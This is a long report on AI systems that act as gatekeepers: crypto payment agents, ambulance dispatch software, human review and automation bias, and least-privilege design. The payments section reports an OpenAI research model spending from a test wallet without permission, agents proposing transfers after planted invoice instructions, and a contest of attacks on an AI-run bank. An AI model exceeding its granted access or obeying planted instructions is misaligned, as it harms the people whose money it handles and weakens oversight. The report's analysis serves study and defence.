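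An agent can lose a large sum without being manipulated. *Holding Agents Accountable* also recounts how an agent called Lobstar Wilde sent its entire holding of about 52 million tokens, worth $450,000 by its operator's estimate, to a stranger who had asked for about $320. Reports describe this as an error. A human treasurer might also mistype an amount, but would probably notice that a payment 1,400 times too large had emptied the account.

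Agents can waste money in less spectacular ways. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) had 12 models buy information for financial decisions on a client's behalf. In 80 tasks with simulated sellers, nine of the models fell for a seller's trap at least once, mostly by accepting repeat charges or prices above the list price. The researchers, who work for the company BlockRun, estimate that the models wasted between $21 and $71 of every $100. That estimate includes the cost of running the models and money spent on poor research answers, so dishonest sellers caused only part of the waste.

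Attackers can also arrive quickly once there is something to win. *APort Vault*, a paper on payment agents, describes a public contest in which people competed for a share of $6,500 in prizes by trying to get money out of an AI-run bank. Of the 4,371 attempts between March and August 2026, almost 98 percent came in the first week. A bank that reviewed its agent's errors once a month could fail to notice an attack like this until it was over.

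An agent may also spend from a wallet that nobody gave it. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI research model used a funded test wallet without permission when it needed to pay fees to test a trading app. The tokens had little real-world value, but a spending limit on the agent's own wallet would not have stopped the agent from using them.

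*Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) describes a small experiment comparing a model's own caution with an external check. Claude Opus 5.5 and a smaller model, Claude Haiku, each operated a cryptocurrency wallet in ten tasks, six of which contained a planted instruction, such as an invoice with a false address. Opus proposed a harmful transfer in one of the six. Haiku proposed the same one and, by its own account, attempted two others, which a safety filter blocked. A list of permitted recipients blocked the transfer both models proposed, but two language-model judges approved an equivalent one.

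## Emergency calls: AI that helps decide who gets an ambulance

An ambulance service cannot undo a ten-minute delay for a patient whose heart has stopped, whereas a bank can reopen an account it froze by mistake. The caller has no time to appeal and can only ring again. Perhaps for this reason, AI on emergency lines mostly advises the people who make the decisions. It has more authority on non-emergency lines, where it decides which callers get to speak to a person.

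### From call to vehicle

When someone in Copenhagen dials 112, the European emergency number, the police answer and bring a medical dispatcher onto the line, usually a nurse. The dispatcher asks what has happened and whether the patient is awake and breathing, decides how urgent the case is, and sends a vehicle. If the patient's heart seems to have stopped, the dispatcher also tells the caller how to give cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) until the ambulance arrives.

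Other centres divide the work differently. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) describes two Swedish regions where a nurse asks questions from a program that uses fixed rules to turn the answers into a priority code. Priority 1 means an ambulance with lights and sirens, and priority 2 means one without them. The program can also recommend that the nurse refer the patient to other care. A separate ambulance dispatcher then picks the vehicle. The two regions have 32 ambulances at peak hours for about half a million people, and they usually hold one back for the next priority 1 call, so priority 2 patients often wait.

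A code that is too low works like a false denial because help comes late or not at all, while one that is too high is a false approval that may harm someone else who needed the same ambulance.

### Where software decides and where it advises

The table shows four uses of AI and what the software settles in each.

| Use | Example | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing emergency calls | Norfolk, Virginia | Staff, who can read the call as text while it goes on |
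| Warning of a possible cardiac arrest | Copenhagen | The dispatcher, who may ignore the warning |
| Suggesting which waiting patient goes first | Two Swedish regions | The dispatcher, after talking to the nurses |
| Answering the non-emergency line | Norfolk, San Diego County and others | The software, which chooses whether to transfer the caller |

Software that ranks emergency patients counts as high-risk under EU law, but few services seem to rely on it. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviewed 18 studies published since 2021 and concluded that AI "remains far from routine implementation". Steven Summerlin, who manages Norfolk's emergency call centre, does not expect AI to handle emergency calls during his career, according to WVTF's *Calling Norfolk police for something that's not an emergency?* (2026).

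Automated non-emergency lines are spreading faster. In San Diego County, the same operators answer both 911 and non-emergency calls, so a question about a barking dog can tie up an operator trained for emergencies, according to Police1's *How San Diego County uses AI to answer non-emergency calls*. The automated systems answer routine questions, redirect callers to other departments and transfer emergencies to a dispatcher. In Sparks, Nevada, the software answers every call to the non-emergency number. Police1's *How AI is helping a Nevada police department reduce non-emergency dispatch calls* reports that local dispatchers helped write its transfer rules and tested them for four months. Salt Lake County plans to start a similar service in 30 languages on 4 December, according to KSL's *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line*.

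An AI system that answers non-emergency calls cannot refuse anyone an ambulance, but it can keep a caller from reaching the dispatcher who would send one. Someone with mild chest pain might well call the non-emergency number because she isn't sure it is serious. She reaches a dispatcher if the software recognises the danger or, in Norfolk, if she asks for a person. *Calif. sheriff's department to answer non-emergency calls with AI* (Figueroa, 2026) reports that San Diego County's software also queues callers for a dispatcher when it cannot tell what they need. In Anoka County, Minnesota, dispatchers check the transcripts afterwards, according to FOX 9's *Anoka County AI*. That check can correct the details of a parking complaint, but it may come too late to help someone having a heart attack.

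### The Copenhagen trial

The best-known experiment with AI on emergency calls took place in Copenhagen between September 2018 and December 2019. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested a program that transcribed each call and estimated the probability that the patient's heart had stopped, updating the estimate every second. When the estimate passed a threshold, the program could put a warning on the dispatcher's main screen.

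For each call the program flagged, a random number determined whether the dispatcher saw the warning. The researchers later checked the calls against Denmark's register of cardiac arrests. They removed the false alarms and some other cases, such as those where someone had started CPR before calling, which left 654 confirmed arrests.

| | Warning shown | Warning hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
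| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time until recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher began CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Yet the program had correctly flagged all 654 arrests. Where dispatchers saw its warning, it came about 20 seconds before they recognised the arrest themselves. In 22 cases the dispatcher had a correct warning on screen but never recognised the arrest.

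The effect was small partly because the dispatchers had little room to improve. The researchers planned the trial to detect a gain of 10 percentage points, but dispatchers without warnings already recognised 90.5 percent of these arrests, so even obeying every warning could have added only 9.5 points. The trial also fell short of the 712 cases it needed. By a rough calculation, its result is compatible with anything from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 6.8, so the warnings may have helped somewhat.

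Dispatchers also had little reason to trust the program over what they heard on the call. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the program did not explain its predictions. A dispatcher who had just heard that the patient was breathing could not find out what had triggered the warning. Blomberg and colleagues write that they should have given dispatchers more training. They also want the program to raise fewer false alarms.

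### Why most of the warnings were wrong

The program flagged 5,242 calls that entered the trial. Of these flags, 959 (18 percent) were correct and 4,283 were false. Dispatchers across the whole centre saw about five warnings a day, of which about one was correct.

The program was nevertheless good at its task. It caught 85.0 percent of all arrests, compared with 77.5 percent for the dispatchers, and it wrongly flagged only 2.6 percent of the other calls. Most of its warnings were false for the same reason that most of a bank's fraud alerts are: cardiac arrests are rare, accounting for 1,110 of the 169,049 calls it processed. If *p* is the share of calls that concern an arrest, *s* the share of arrests the program catches and *f* the share of other calls it wrongly flags, then

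share of warnings that are right = (*p* × *s*) ÷ (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*).

Based on the trial's figures, the program would correctly flag about 944 cardiac arrests and wrongly flag about 4,366 other calls, so 17.8 percent of its warnings would be right. If one call in ten were for a cardiac arrest, 78 percent of its warnings would be right.

The program would have to flag less than 0.6 percent of ordinary calls in Copenhagen, while still catching as many cardiac arrests, for half of its warnings to be right. The dispatchers wrongly suspected an arrest in only 0.4 percent of ordinary calls, but they missed more real arrests than the program did.

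Acting on every warning in the trial would have meant recognising 54 more cardiac arrests and sending 1,519 more ambulances, a 2.7 percent increase in emergency dispatches. That is 28 ambulances for each additional arrest recognised. A city with ambulances to spare might accept this, since CPR in the first minutes can save a life, but where patients are already waiting, sending some of those 28 would make other patients wait longer.

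### Choosing between patients who are already waiting

When two patients are waiting and one ambulance becomes free, the dispatcher has to choose who gets it. Spangler and colleagues tested a program that suggests which patient to choose. It estimated each patient's risk from the nurse's notes and the answers to her questions, then marked the patient at highest risk on the dispatcher's screen. The dispatcher spoke to the nurses before deciding where to send the ambulance.

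The trial compared 1,245 such situations, some with the suggestion and some without. The researchers counted a decision as correct if the ambulance went to the patient with the worst vital signs, such as pulse and breathing rate, or if the patients tied. Dispatchers were correct 68.3 percent of the time with the suggestion and 62.5 percent without it. Choosing at random would have been correct 55.7 percent of the time.

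Here the advice changed dispatchers' choices. Those who saw the suggestion chose the patient it recommended 80.9 percent of the time, compared with 54.0 percent for those who did not see it. The result may differ from Copenhagen's partly because accepting this advice did not require sending an extra ambulance.

The benefit is less certain. The researchers stopped early, for reasons connected with a doctoral thesis, and the result was barely statistically significant. They estimated some missing vital signs with a method that uses random numbers, and they acknowledge that different random numbers could have made the result insignificant. Dispatchers may also have repeated the comparison when they did not get a suggestion. Lee, Kim and Chang rate the trial's risk of bias as high. The trial's researchers identified no safety incidents, but they included only patients whom a nurse had already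 judged to be low priority.

### Language models on calls and notes

Neither trial used a language model. Researchers have tested language models mainly on written cases, and *DispatchMAS* (2025) reports that earlier evaluations found moderate-to-strong agreement with paramedics. In one study covered by Lee, Kim and Chang, GPT-4o Mini agreed with paramedics about which ambulance request was most urgent 76.5 percent of the time, and 93.8 percent when the paramedics were unanimous.

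It also matters whether a model overrates or underrates urgency. Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, had models decide from a nurse's brief notes whether a caller needed an ambulance, an emergency department, an appointment or care at home. Models asked directly overrated the urgency of up to 44 percent of cases, and up to 50 percent in one subset. ChatGPT Health also overrated urgency, but it underrated half of the true emergencies.

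The researchers then had the model choose the guideline that nurses use for the complaint and answer its questions, so that the guideline determined the result. This cut the rate of overly urgent ratings to at most 2 percent, and few cases were rated too low. The model still has to interpret the notes, and one wrong answer could produce the wrong result. Janiszewski and colleagues work for Vstorm, the company that developed the system, so an outside test would be useful.

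The priority a model gives a call can also depend on who is involved. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, gave 11 models pairs of invented police calls that differed only in a person's apparent religion, sex or race. The models assigned each call one of five priority levels, from a report that needs no officer to an immediate specialised response. Changing that detail shifted the priority by an average of 0.015 levels for violence in progress and 0.207 levels for ambiguous calls, such as a man loitering near a monument.

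The shifts went in both directions. When a man left a bag at a subway station, signs that he was Muslim raised the call's priority by an average of 0.385 levels in English. When a caller reported that a man had followed her home, describing him as Black lowered the priority by 0.220. Police might then confront the man at the station sooner and take longer to reach the woman who was followed.

DeepSeek V3.2 shifted about eight times as much as Llama 4 Maverick, so a police force could reduce the problem by choosing a different model. But a consistent model can still be wrong. Guey and colleagues designed one hostage call as an example of the highest level, yet they report that every model put it one level lower.

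### Callers whom software may misunderstand

A dispatcher who cannot make out a word can ask the caller to repeat it, but a transcription program may write down the wrong one. Lee, Kim and Chang describe tests on simulated French emergency calls in which the speech recogniser Whisper made 35.8 errors per 100 words, while a program trained on such calls made 16.1. Many of these errors would be harmless, but losing the "not" from "he's not breathing" could be fatal.

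A later study of the Copenhagen program's mistakes found that missed cardiac arrests often involved language barriers, misleading descriptions of symptoms, or callers who said the patient was breathing normally. A person whose heart has just stopped may still gasp, and a frightened relative can mistake this for breathing. These calls are also hard for human dispatchers, so software may fail where dispatchers most need help. Accents, dialects and background noise can cause more errors. A service in 30 languages could help callers who would otherwise wait for an interpreter, but a centre should test it on distressed speakers of each language before relying on it.

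Hoaxes are a different problem, because one person with synthetic voices could place many false calls at once, each sounding like a different caller. An automated line could answer them all. The maker of the system in Lake County, Indiana, says it has handled up to 300 calls at once in training, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls*. But if each caller described an emergency, the software would transfer every call to a human dispatcher. A hundred such calls lasting three minutes each would take five hours of staff time. Dispatchers could not safely hang up on every artificial voice, because some people with speech impairments use one.

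### London, 1992

Dispatch software without any AI has failed badly. On 26 October 1992, the London Ambulance Service put a new program in charge of choosing which ambulance to send. South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) attributes the breakdown that followed to the program's need for almost perfect information about every ambulance's location and availability.

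The program did not get that information, because radio signals failed in some places and crews sometimes pressed the wrong status button or none at all. It then sent two ambulances to one incident, or a distant ambulance when a nearer one was free. Each problem produced messages that staff had to handle, and the growing list slowed the program and scrolled off their screens. People who had waited too long rang again, which kept new callers from getting through. At the worst point, phones rang for an average of about 10 minutes before anyone answered. Some ambulances took several hours to arrive, according to The Independent's *Report prompts resignation of ambulance boss*.

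26 October was not an especially busy day, and the inquiry found that the software worked as it had before. For months, staff had used it alongside paper records, corrected its information and overridden its suggestions. That day, managers took away the paper and had staff use only the program's choices. This is unusually direct evidence that more authority can turn a tolerable program into a dangerous one. The comparison is imperfect because managers also rearranged the control room and merged three areas of the city into one, and too few people were answering calls.

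The service went back to a partly manual system, which stopped working shortly after 2 a.m. on 4 November. A programmer had left in code that used up a little memory every time an ambulance went out, and after three weeks there was none left. The backup did not take over, and nobody had tested it with the equipment then in use. Staff switched to paper, and the disruption was limited because few people call at that hour. Still, the fault disabled computer dispatching for the whole city, whereas a dispatcher's mistake usually affects one patient.

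The number of people who died as a result is disputed. *Safety failure*, an account of the collapse, puts it at about 20 but presents this only as a belief. The Independent reported that the ambulance service had given evidence at more than 20 coroners' courts since the breakdown, but the inquiry stated that no coroner had concluded that a late ambulance caused a death.

The Copenhagen program's servers were too small, and it failed to process a quarter of the calls during the trial. Those callers still spoke to a dispatcher, because the program only gave advice. If a system that answers every call to a non-emergency line fails, the calls go back to staff, and a centre that has since cut staff may not be able to cope.

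### The delays that already exist

There is no good evidence yet that AI dispatch has harmed a patient, but most of the research could not have found such harm. Of the 18 studies that Lee, Kim and Chang reviewed, 14 developed models on past records or tested them on scenarios and simulated calls. News reports on the automated lines give the number of calls handled but not the number of emergencies missed. In Lake County, for example, the line handled more than 35,000 calls in six months.

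Understaffing already causes delays. Guey and colleagues cite a survey of 774 American centres that found one in four dispatch positions vacant between 2019 and 2022. Figueroa reports that non-emergency callers in San Diego County who needed a dispatcher waited an average of 128 seconds on one day shortly after the AI system started, compared with 211 seconds on the same day a year earlier. Two days are too few to show that the software shortened the wait. In Norfolk, the software handles over 40 percent of non-emergency calls. Summerlin thinks this could lead to faster emergency responses, according to WTKR's *Norfolk uses artificial intelligence to handle thousands of non-emergency calls*, but he gave no data showing that it has.

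An automated non-emergency line could even help people who call it in an emergency. Suppose 500 of its 100,000 callers in a year have an emergency, and the software recognises 98 percent of these cases. Then 490 people reach a dispatcher without waiting several minutes on hold, while 10 get an answer that doesn't address their emergency. Some of the 10 would then dial 911, but others might take the answer to mean they needn't worry.

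A centre would have trouble finding those 10 missed emergencies by spot checks. If the software completed 40,000 calls on its own, a random sample of 1,000 would contain an average of 0.25 missed emergencies. The centre could learn more by searching for people who called 911 again from the same number soon after the software had ended their call, and by comparing the remaining calls with hospital admissions.

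## What human reviewers catch

When critics point out an AI gatekeeper's errors, the organisation using it usually replies that a person makes the final decision. The three largest Medicare Advantage insurers told the Senate this about denials, and Doctronic says the same about prescriptions outside Utah's pilot. If that is true, few of the system's errors should get through. The number that do depends on which cases the person sees, what she can find out about them, and whether she notices mistakes.

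### Four arrangements

"A person decides" can describe four arrangements, each of which misses different errors.

| What the person reviews | Example | Errors that get past her |
|---|---|---|
| Every case | First phase of Utah's prescription pilot | Those she does not recognise |
| A sample | Monthly checks planned for the pilot's third phase | All those outside the sample, and those she does not recognise |
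| Cases the system refers to her | Automated non-emergency lines | Those where the system gives no sign of doubt |
| Appeals | Insurers' refusals of care | Nearly all false approvals, and false denials of people who don't appeal |

Reviewing every case leaves the reviewer little time for each one, even though it sounds safest. In 42 hours, she can read 500 of 10,000 cases for five minutes each, or all of them for 15 seconds each. Cigna's doctors formally reviewed every claim, at 1.2 seconds per claim.

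Referral saves time by sending the reviewer only the difficult cases, but the system has to recognise which ones are difficult. If it refers only cases where its confidence is below 90 percent, a wrong verdict with 97 percent confidence never reaches the reviewer. In Utah, physicians wanted more information on about 9 percent of the prescription renewals that the AI had not referred. A planted instruction that changes a verdict could also suppress the referral. The European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) lists as a flawed assumption the belief that systems will hand unusual cases to a human.

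### Deferring to the machine

Even a reviewer who sees the right case may accept the wrong verdict. Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, and they distinguish two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it. In a commission error, she adopts a wrong recommendation. One measure of how far advice moves someone is

weight of advice = (final judgment − first judgment) ÷ (advice − first judgment).

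If a doctor first puts a risk at 40 percent, sees that the system's estimate is 60 and settles on 50, she has given the advice a weight of 0.5, meaning she moved half the distance towards it. Moving partway is often sensible, because a competent second opinion improves most estimates. It becomes a problem when she moves as far towards bad advice as towards good advice.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate in view. The AI made them more accurate overall. But experts switched from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's estimate, at a rate of about 7 percent. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate.

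Half of the images had a time limit. Time pressure did not make these switches more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger, and the experts relied more on the AI. More experienced experts relied on it less.

Other experiments have found much stronger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

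| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

By contrast, *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians caught the error in three quarters of the cases. Part of the difference may be due to how hard the outputs were to check. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more when an output is harder to verify, and explanations from the system do not reliably help and sometimes increase trust in a wrong answer.

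Training in the weaknesses of language models does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered critical evaluation of AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70 percent of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

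Doctors given sound recommendations scored 84.9 percent for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3 percent. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 and 76.1 percent of cases, respectively. These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on those, the second group got about 62 percent of the flawed cases right, which means they resisted the bad advice more often than not. The trial had no group working without AI, so part of the gap may come from good advice helping the first group rather than bad advice hurting the second. *Cognitive reshaping* also describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did have a baseline, and wrong advice pushed accuracy significantly below it.

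### Biased recommendations

Unlike a wrong diagnosis, bias against a group may not be visible in an individual case, because each choice can look reasonable on its own. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people correct for such bias in AI recommendations. Its 528 online participants completed 1,526 usable hiring scenarios. In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four of the applicants were about equally qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was plainly unsuitable. The researchers simulated the AI recommendations so that they could set the bias.

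The table shows the results for well-paid jobs such as construction manager.

| Recommendations | Share favouring white applicants | Chance that a participant chose mostly white applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Even-handed | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Completely biased towards white applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased against white applicants | 26% | 25% |
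| Completely biased against white applicants | 0% | 9% |

When the system was moderately biased, the participants reproduced its preferences almost exactly. Some who rated the recommendations as poor still followed them often. However, the participants were not professional recruiters, and the four suitable applicants were so alike that following the advice never meant passing over a better applicant. Professional recruiters might resist the advice more when the files contain a reason to.

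Professionals did follow advice less closely in an experiment for the European Commission. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes how 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or played a lending game, and the professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done well. One third decided alone, another third had advice from a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a program that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the program might lead them to discriminate.

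The warning made no detectable difference, since the professionals followed both programs equally. Even when a program rated one applicant well ahead, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Yet this weak influence reversed the group's overall gender bias. Professionals deciding alone had favoured women, while those with the biased program favoured men. No single choice would have revealed the change, so a reviewer who handles one file at a time needs someone else to compare the totals.

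### When the reviewer sees only the summary

When an AI system summarizes a long file and recommends a verdict, the summary may misrepresent the file, or the verdict may not follow from the summary. A reviewer who reads the summary but not the file can catch the second error but not the first.

*Bias in the Tails* (2026) compares how language models summarise résumés under different names. In one pair written by GPT-4o-mini, both summaries recommend the candidate for a post as a senior scientist. The first mentions project management and system implementation and says the candidate suits an "innovative environment". The second mentions user consultation instead and stresses communication. The researchers chose this pair for its large contrast, so it does not show how often such differences occur. Both summaries are fluent and favourable, so a recruiter who saw only the second would have no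 reason to suspect that anything was missing.

Giving the reviewer the original document solves this for a résumé, which exists before the system reads it, but it helps less when the system also gathers the evidence. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes a version of AMIE, an experimental diagnostic AI, that interviews the patient and writes a clinical note but is not allowed to give individual medical advice. A physician later reviews the material and authorises whatever the patient is told. This keeps the decision with the physician, but if the AI never asks about chest pain, the symptom may appear in neither the note nor the transcript, and the physician can then find it only by contacting the patient.

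### What a sample can find

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions, of which ten contain a serious error, and a reviewer checks a random share *f* of them. These figures are invented. The chance that her sample includes at least one of the ten is about

1 − (1 − *f*)¹⁰.

She must also recognise the error when she reads the case. The last two columns of the table assume that she recognises half.

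| Cases reviewed | Chance that the sample includes an error | Chance that she finds one | Average number found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (5%) | 40% | 22% | 0.25 |
| 1,000 (10%) | 65% | 40% | 0.5 |
| 2,600 (26%) | 95% | 75% | 1.3 |

Even the largest sample leaves nearly nine of the ten errors uncorrected. Sampling can therefore show that a system has a problem, but it protects few of the people affected unless someone then searches for similar cases.

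A reviewer can do better if she knows where serious errors are likely. Suppose eight of the ten are among the 1,000 decisions about blood thinners. If she uses 400 of her 500 reviews on those decisions, her sample has a 98 percent chance of including at least one of the eight. She should still spread the other 100 over the remaining 9,000 decisions, because she may be wrong about where the errors are.

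Attackers can also learn to avoid targeted checks. If an insurer reviews only claims above £1,000, a fraudster can file ten claims for £990 with no risk of review, whereas a random 5 percent check would have a 40 percent chance of picking at least one. He may not need inside information to find the rule, because he could submit honest claims of different kinds and note which ones take a day longer. An insurer can make this harder by giving every claim some chance of review and paying reviewed and unreviewed claims after the same delay.

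### Better review

Reviewers can improve with the right help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating and a coloured traffic light. The rating was an average from three language models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, though the true benefit could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

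The traffic light showed reviewers where to look, which a general warning cannot do. It might work less well outside the trial, because the errors in the trial were planted. Three other models may easily spot a mistake that a researcher has inserted but miss one that they would have made themselves, in which case the light would be green for a wrong answer.

A reviewer also needs conditions that a display can't provide. Roy and colleagues name three: access to the source evidence, a defined task and the authority to act on discrepancies. The task might be to check the résumé for each required qualification, rather than to judge whether the shortlist "looks right". A fourth condition is time, because an employer that gives a recruiter 15 seconds per file is in effect choosing to have her agree with the system.

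Reviewers must be able to overrule the system without penalty. Staff at naviHealth reportedly risked discipline if patients' stays departed too far from the forecast. The penalty can also be small and unintended. If agreeing takes one click and disagreeing requires a ten-minute written justification, a reviewer with a full queue will tend to agree. In follow-up interviews, the professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted guidance on when to override the system, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right.

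An employer could give the reviewer that feedback by planting cases with known mistakes in her work, telling her how many she caught, and withdrawing the cases before they affect anyone. If she catches 60 of 100 planted errors and also finds 12 real ones, there were probably about 20 real errors in total, provided that the real and planted errors were equally hard to spot. Wilson and colleagues used the unsuitable fifth applicant in a similar way. Participants chose him in 15 percent of the original 2,300 trials, although the system never recommended him. The researchers discarded those trials, but an employer would have to treat them as a finding about its reviewers.

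Without such tests, the reviewer may mainly serve to take the blame. The European Union's paper cites Madeleine Elish's term for this, the "moral crumple zone". The term comes from the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver, but here the person protects the technology's reputation.

### Compared with human gatekeepers

People made these decisions before AI did, and made them too badly for a reviewer's judgment to serve as the standard. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2004 American experiment in which résumés with white-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. In the European study, Germans preferred German applicants and Italians preferred Italians, and some professionals overrode the fair program to suit such preferences. In Copenhagen, dispatchers missed more cardiac arrests than the program did. A forged payslip can deceive a loan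 officer as easily as it can deceive a model.

Giving people the last word can therefore make results worse. Roy and colleagues cite research that linked managers' exceptions to the recommendations of a hiring test with employees who stayed for less time. Let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that a reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of its correct verdicts that she wrongly overturns. She reduces the total number of errors only when

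*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*.

Suppose a system gets 2 percent of 10,000 cases wrong, and a reviewer corrects 60 percent of those 200 errors, or 120. If she also overturns 1 percent of the 9,800 correct verdicts, she adds 98 errors, for a net gain of only 22. If she overturns 2 percent, she adds 196 errors, more than she corrects. The more accurate the system, the fewer correct verdicts she can overturn before doing net harm. With a system error rate of 0.5 percent, and if she still corrects 60 percent of errors, that limit is about 0.3 percent of correct verdicts. She may still be worth having above that limit if the errors she corrects are dangerous and the ones she adds are trivial.

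A fair test compares the person alone, the system alone and the two together on the same cases. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a 2024 trial, did this with 50 physicians. Each had an hour for up to six written cases and was randomly assigned to use either the usual reference sources alone or those sources plus a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with the model had a median score of 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. On these cases, then, the physicians mostly failed to use advice that was better than their own judgment, which is the opposite of automation bias. But the written cases already contained the relevant facts, which a doctor in a clinic first has to get from the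 patient.

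## What limits on authority can and cannot do

Neither a model nor the person reviewing it catches every error, so engineers also try to limit the damage an uncaught error can do. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) advises anyone who deploys an agent to plan as if the model were malicious, because nobody can yet fully protect a model against planted instructions or ensure that users give it unambiguous ones. On that assumption, the damage an agent can do depends mainly on the capabilities people have given it, some of which they can take away.

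### Least privilege and the confused deputy

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of *least privilege*, that every program and user should have only the access the job requires. A model that summarises an insurance claim needs to read that claim, but not the other 50,000 or an email account. If its access is limited this way, a planted instruction that takes effect can expose one file at most. David C suggests that designers imagine an attacker with direct access to each tool they connect to a model, because a successful prompt injection amounts to that. However, an agent with fewer capabilities is less useful, and someone has to work out what each job needs.

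A program can also misuse a permission that it does need. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. The billing records were in the same directory. One customer, who had no permission to change the billing file, named it as the destination for his output, and the compiler used its own permission to write over it.

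Hardy points out that the code that did the damage was correct when Tymshare wrote it and became wrong when the company gave the compiler the extra permission. From then on the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and no way to indicate which it was using. Hardy's solution was the *capability*, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use a particular object. A customer would hand the compiler a ticket for his own file. He could not direct the compiler to the billing records because he would have no ticket for them.

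A claims office can use the same idea by giving the model access only to the claim under review. A planted instruction to approve a friend's claim will then fail. But this limit can't block a claimant's planted instruction to approve his own claim, because the model needs permission to decide that claim.

### Three requirements for a security gatekeeper

In computer security, a gatekeeper called the *reference monitor* checks every attempt to use a file or device against a set of rules. The idea goes back to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. A current NIST standard, reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*, requires that the system always consult the monitor, that nobody be able to tamper with it, and that it be small enough to analyze and test completely.

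A list of permitted drugs in ordinary software can meet all three. The software checks every renewal, patients cannot edit the list, and an engineer can read the whole program in an afternoon. The program may not stay that simple, though. As Tymshare added exceptions, its rule for when a program could open a file grew to contain fourteen "ands" and "ors", and Hardy found that each new exception made some previously secure program insecure.

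A language model can meet only the first requirement, and only if the software around it sends every application through it. An applicant cannot change the model's weights, but his text becomes part of the model's input, so he can tamper with how it treats his own case. The model is also far too large for anyone to work out what it will do with every possible input.

Testing does not make up for this. Anderson's report discusses "tiger teams", groups that tried to break into computers to test their security. Every known team had succeeded, but according to the report, if a team failed, one could conclude only that "the security state of the system is unknown". Likewise, a model that withstands a thousand attacks may still fail against a different one.

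A human loan officer would fail the same two requirements, because people can talk him into a bad decision and nobody can verify his brain. Banks still employ loan officers, but they don't let one officer pay out millions alone. A model can likewise be useful as long as it is not the only barrier to an outcome that must never happen.

However, a reference monitor can enforce only precisely written rules, such as "no more than 90 days' supply". It cannot decide whether a patient still needs her tablets, which is the kind of question a clinic adopts a model to answer.

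### The verdict is the task

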